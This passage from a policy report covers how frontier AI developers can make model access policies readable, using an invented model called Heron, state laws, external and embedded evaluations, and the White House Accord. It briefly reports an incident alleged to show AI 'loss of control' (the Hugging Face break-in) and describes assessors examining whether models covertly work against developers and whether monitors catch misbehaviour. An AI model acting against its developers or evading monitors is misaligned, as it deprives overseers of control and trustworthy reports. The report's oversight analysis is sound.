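For essential work, a foreign customer should keep a downloaded model that it has tested on its own tasks, even if it prefers a hosted one. Running the downloaded model on hardware rented from an American cloud company would still leave the customer partly dependent on an American company.

### Ranking the failures

Engineers often rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to decide what to fix first. This method can mislead a developer by ranking a mild failure above a severe one. Suppose an order that shuts Heron down worldwide rates 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 2 for difficulty of detection, for a score of 40. A location check that locks out travellers rates 3, 8 and 2, for a score of 48, so the developer would repair the location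 check first.

The ratings are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily 3.3 times as bad, so multiplying the ratings gives a number with no clear meaning. In 2019, American and German carmakers' associations replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with a table that gives the most weight to severity. A developer should use real units such as user-hours where it can, and review every failure that could stop the whole service, however unlikely it seems.

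Another weakness of a list is that it treats failures separately, while a single order can cause several at once. The June letter cut off customers and also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from working on the models. Heron's list gives each of these failures its own row and fallback, but the fallback for customers might depend on engineers who have just lost access. The developer should rehearse at least one emergency in which failures from several rows happen together.

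The probabilities are mostly guesses. No earlier order resembled the June letter, so nobody could have calculated its likelihood from past cases. But a developer can often decide without a precise figure. Suppose that preparing to separate users within an hour costs $200,000 a year, and that each needless user-hour of lost access costs $2. The shutdown in the first example would then cost $987,000, so the preparation pays for itself if the chance of such an order is more than about 20 per cent a year. Colleagues who put the chance at 30 and 60 per cent can therefore agree to spend the money.

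The separation time requires less guesswork because the developer can run a drill. Its staff sort a copy of the customer records, and the developer times them and checks a sample for mistakes. If the drill takes nine days instead of the planned 72 hours, the developer learns this while its customers still have access.

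## Making the policy readable to states, partners and employees

Even if a developer has prepared for every failure on its list, governments, partners and staff may still not know what access to expect. They need a version of the access policy that they can plan around. A policy is readable if each of them can tell from it what access they will have, what would change that access, and whom to ask.

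A strict policy can be clear. "The public may not use Heron to write exploits, and we will review this rule on 1 June" denies most readers a capability, but they know what is prohibited and when the developer will review the rule. "We offer appropriate access to responsible users" is unclear, however many people the developer admits, because readers can't tell whether they qualify.

The developer can test the policy by giving it to ten people each from governments, partners and its own staff, asking them to predict the outcome of a few ordinary cases, and comparing their predictions with what its access team would do. If readers can't tell what would happen, a rule is probably missing. A confident wrong prediction is worse, because the reader would have acted on it.

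### What each reader needs

An official deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know what it can do. The developer should provide test results with and without safeguards, and describe the conditions of each test. The official also needs a contact who can switch off one capability, or the whole model, at any hour. In June Anthropic complained that the government had described the jailbreak only verbally. If the two sides had agreed on a written channel in advance, both would have had a record.

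Governments also need evidence that the limits hold, such as the results of outsiders' attempts to break the safeguards and how long the last withdrawal drill took. Some get part of this evidence through testing agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes. Governments without such an agreement have to rely mainly on what the developer publishes.

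Partners need eligibility rules, notice periods, a fallback option and a way to appeal. A single notice period for every change would be misleading, because the developer controls only some changes. It can promise 60 days' notice of a price change. It cannot promise advance notice of a government order, but it can promise to tell customers within an hour.

De Mooy says a government that restricts a developer's model should give the developer a written explanation of the evidence and the standard it applied, a way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. A developer could give its own customers much the same when it restricts their access. A security firm that loses access to exploit writing would then know whether to fix its login system, send better documents or find another supplier.

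Employees need to know which models they may use in their role, and whether their nationality matters. The lockout of Anthropic's foreign staff in June showed that it can suddenly start to matter. Each person should see their own status on a private page, so that nobody has to discuss their immigration papers with a manager to find out whether they can work. The policy should also name the person who decides and give employees two ways to object. The access team should quickly correct misclassifications, while concerns that the company is giving a dangerous capability to the wrong customers should go through a channel that bypasses the people who approved it.

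### What developers publish

Developers already publish a lot, but they spread it over documents with different purposes.

| Document | What readers can learn | What they usually still cannot predict |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results and known weaknesses at release | Whether their own access will change |
| Safety framework | Which capabilities call for stronger safeguards | Who will qualify for an exemption |
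| Supported-country list | Where customers may use the service | What happens if a government changes the rules |
| Programme terms | How to apply and which uses the developer forbids | How it weighs one applicant against another |

A partner would have to read all four documents to work out its position, and they can change on different days. OpenAI's table of Daybreak models, described in the section on tiers, is one of the better examples because customers can look up their model and tier in one place. It still lacks a date or condition for the next change.

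### What state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that lists the model's intended uses, the general restrictions on those uses, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows much of the same approach.

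| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois needs a separate legal check, since a developer cannot assume that its duties or dates match those of either state.

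The California and New York laws are mainly about catastrophic risk. They help governments more than partners, because neither law requires a developer to publish its criteria for a trusted access programme, give notice before removing a customer, or hear an appeal. California's rules on contact details and use restrictions come closest to meeting the readability test.

California also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. A salesperson who notices that a banned customer has returned may not be covered, so developers should open the channel to all employees.

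A state can also sue a developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face break-in. These are allegations, but they give developers a reason to keep accurate records of what their models did and who could use them.

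### What stays unpublished

Outsiders still cannot see the federal framework for reviewing models, the full lists of early partners, or how developers weigh applications. Developers also do not publish most of their rules for staff.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. Thieves could use a list of every organisation with access to a powerful hacking model to choose whose logins to steal. That justifies withholding the names, but not the eligibility criteria or the number of organisations in each tier. Staff rules can also stay internal, as long as staff can find them.

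### How much outsiders can check

Readers also need some assurance that the policy is accurate, which a developer can get from outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for these evaluators.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | When it fits |
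|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible words | Substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect the model's internal workings fully and train it further | Comprehensive information, for example on training data and safeguards | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

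The authors think the levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which does not define "appropriate" concretely.

Evaluators need time as much as technical access. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With a few weeks, evaluators could design tests for a particular model and repeat the ones that gave odd results. They would then be less likely to miss a dangerous capability or report one that isn't there.

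More access to a model creates more risks. An evaluator who can train the model further could remove its safeguards, and even the probabilities it assigns to words can reveal details of its size and design. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the defence institute RUSI, sets out these risks in an access-risk matrix. The matrix pairs six types of access, from sending requests to reaching the training data or computing infrastructure, with seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation, safety bypass, accidental exposure, stolen logins, and access that continues after the work ends.

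Each pair gets an indicative severity rating, which helps the developer choose controls. For example, an account that expires automatically keeps access from continuing too long, but does little to stop an evaluator from copying data on the first day. The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from counts of real incidents. Google supported the project. The ratings are a reasonable starting point for a contract between a developer and an evaluator.

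To check whether an access policy's limits hold, an evaluator mainly needs test accounts in each tier. The grid for Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, has four types of user and four capabilities, so the evaluator can try 16 combinations and compare each result with the published rule. Black-box access is enough for this, but the evaluator would need deeper access to find out whether Heron is hiding a capability.

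### OpenAI's four assessors

Testing a finished model can miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which began during development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine training, internal use and the company's own monitoring.

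In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms and welcomes the choice of assessors, but agrees that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise.

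| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitors | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
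| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 working days in total if all six work full-time. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, or at most 18 working days in total. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later complained that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

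OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two planned public reports, but Apollo can explain how the removal weakens its conclusions.

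Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This is a good compromise because readers will at least know where the evidence is incomplete, but OpenAI still has a lot of control over what readers can check for themselves.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual researchers and dictates different terms to each organisation. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of its complaint. Payment is a smaller concern with at least one assessor. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk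 assessments, although developers have given it access and free use of their models.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear route for escalating urgent concerns. Apollo's four-month pilot falls far short of this. Jacob Charnock is the first author of both this paper and the one on access levels, so their similar conclusions are not fully independent.

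The bigger limitation for customers is that the assessments concentrate on how models behave during training and internal use. None of the four organisations has announced that it will check whether OpenAI follows its own eligibility rules, answers appeals on time or blocks the countries it claims to block. The reports may therefore not tell a hospital whether it will have access next month.

A developer can commission that check separately. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. The method would suit an access policy. For example, the developer could claim that it answers 95 per cent of appeals within ten working days, and an auditor could check the dates on a random sample of 200.

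### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord has four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the findings. Officials and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

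| Layer | Milestone | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Whether the company made the announcement, but not whether the controls work |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December | Whether the company names a head and gives the team power to stop a release |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December | The auditor's name and scope, if the company publishes them |
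| Board committee | "Aim to" meet by 31 January to review compliance | Whether the meeting took place |

A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will have about 19 US working days before the board committee's deadline, and Charnock and colleagues estimate that the longest evaluations take more than 20. The first board reviews may therefore rely mostly on the company's own account, unless it hired its auditor early. OpenAI, which has linked its four assessments to the Accord, may have done so.

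Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method, although the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they agree, two companies could both announce a successful audit after examining different things. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That describes enforcement fairly, but the milestones still give journalists and customers specific questions to ask in January.

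### An access record for Heron

A developer could meet most of its readers' needs with a one-page access record and a log of changes. Many companies would be tempted to write something like this for Heron:

> We offer Heron to eligible users in supported regions and reserve advanced capabilities for trusted partners. We may change access at any time to keep our services safe. Please contact support with any questions.
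>
> *Change log, March: We updated our access terms to improve clarity and safety.*

All of this could be true, but no reader could use it to predict anything. The following version takes up a page.

| Heron access record | Version 7, 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| General public | Adults in 60 listed countries may use everything except exploit writing, tests on live systems and virus troubleshooting. We go by location, not nationality. |
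| Security firms | Firms with two years of security work and phishing-resistant logins may also write exploits. Live tests need the target's written permission. We decide within 15 working days. |
| Vetted individuals | Up to 2,000 professionals may write exploits but not test live systems. Grace Liddell will review this by 1 June. |
| Virology laboratories | Laboratories may troubleshoot experiments for named projects with current biosafety approval. |
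| Employees | All staff may use the public version. The 400 engineers on the model team may also work with the weights. Nationality makes no difference today. If an order changes that, staff will see their own status on the access page within 2 hours. |
| What could change access | A jailbreak rated 3 or 4 that we cannot fix in 24 hours; misuse by a customer; a government order; the June review. |
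| Notice | 60 days for commercial changes and 14 for stricter eligibility rules. In an emergency we may give none, but we will email customers within 1 hour and explain within 24, unless the law forbids it. |
| Fallback | Wren, until at least 31 December 2027. A US order could cover Wren too, so keep another supplier for essential work. |
| Contacts | Governments: the duty officer, by phone at any hour, who can switch off one capability or all of Heron. Partners: Nadia Osman's team, within 1 working day. Staff: Karin Holm's team, within 4 hours. |
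| Appeals | Someone who did not make the first decision will answer within 10 working days. Existing access continues meanwhile unless we suspect misuse. |

The log shows how the developer applies these rules.

| Date | Change | Reason | Who was affected | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Exploit writing opened to vetted individuals | No confirmed misuse of exploit writing by security firms since October | Up to 2,000 people | Grace Liddell |
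| 12 February | Live testing suspended for 5 days | A firm tested a server that its contract did not cover | 1 of 30 security firms | Nadia Osman |
| 20 January | Biosafety approvals must be less than a year old | One laboratory's approval had lapsed | 10 laboratories, of which 2 had to renew | Nadia Osman |

A small security firm in Kraków can now tell whether it is likely to qualify, and knows that it should hear by the end of the month if it applies this week. A Canadian engineer knows that she can open the weights today and where to look if an order arrives tonight. A government official has a number to call and knows what the person who answers can do. None of them can predict whether the United States will issue another order, but they all know what would happen in the first few hours after one.

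The log gives the number of customers affected without naming the firm that broke the rules. Readers can also use it to compare the developer's conduct with its promises. For example, they will see if the developer keeps citing emergencies to avoid giving notice.

The record is dangerous if it is out of date, so the developer should generate the entries on tiers and countries from the same settings that control the service. The page then updates whenever a setting changes, but a person still has to write the reason.

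### Do published rules help attackers?

Attackers can use a published threshold to stay just below it. If the developer disclosed that it closes an account after ten blocked requests, a careful attacker would stop at nine. The developer should therefore publish what it forbids and who qualifies for access, but keep its detection methods secret. Honest users need to know that they may not write ransomware, but they don't need to know the score at which a classifier flags it.

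Eligibility criteria are harder to separate in this way, because publishing a rule that security firms need two years of past work makes it easier for a fraudster to invent that history. But the fraudster could also learn an unpublished rule by applying several times, while honest firms without a contact at the developer would have to keep guessing. It is better to publish a criterion and check the evidence than to rely on applicants not knowing what to forge.

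Some evidence is classified, and the developer may have no right to release it. De Mooy argues that classification should protect technical findings, not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She proposes a fixed set of five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limit deployment, delay for more evidence, or restrict under a named legal power. She also wants reviewers to publish annual statistics, and a report to an inspector general or Congress if they fail to do so.

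California's law has a similar rule: developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their published documents, but they must describe, where they can, what kind of information they removed and why. This gives a partner some idea of how much it has to accept without checking.

### What happens when a developer rewrites its promises

A developer can also change the policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company matches its safeguards to the risks of its models. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and the policy now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

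A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops while its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous models from developers that take less care. But a pledge to pause matters most under competition, because that is when a company has the most to lose by pausing. The new condition is also harder for outsiders to apply, since they cannot easily tell whether Anthropic has a significant lead. This makes it harder for partners to predict what the company will do.

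Publishing a policy can make such revisions visible and slower, though it cannot prevent them. The developer should keep every old version online, mark the differences, and announce any weaker commitment before it takes effect. Under California's law, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. Because that deadline falls after the change, the requirement helps readers understand why a commitment was weakened but does not give them time to prepare.

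A partner should put the promises it depends on into its contract, including the notice period, the fallback and the appeal. The developer can change its website on its own, but it would normally need the partner's agreement to change those terms. Employees can ask for the same protection in their staff rules, for example a guarantee that nobody loses pay because an order bars them from a model. Governments that want a commitment to last have to pass a law.
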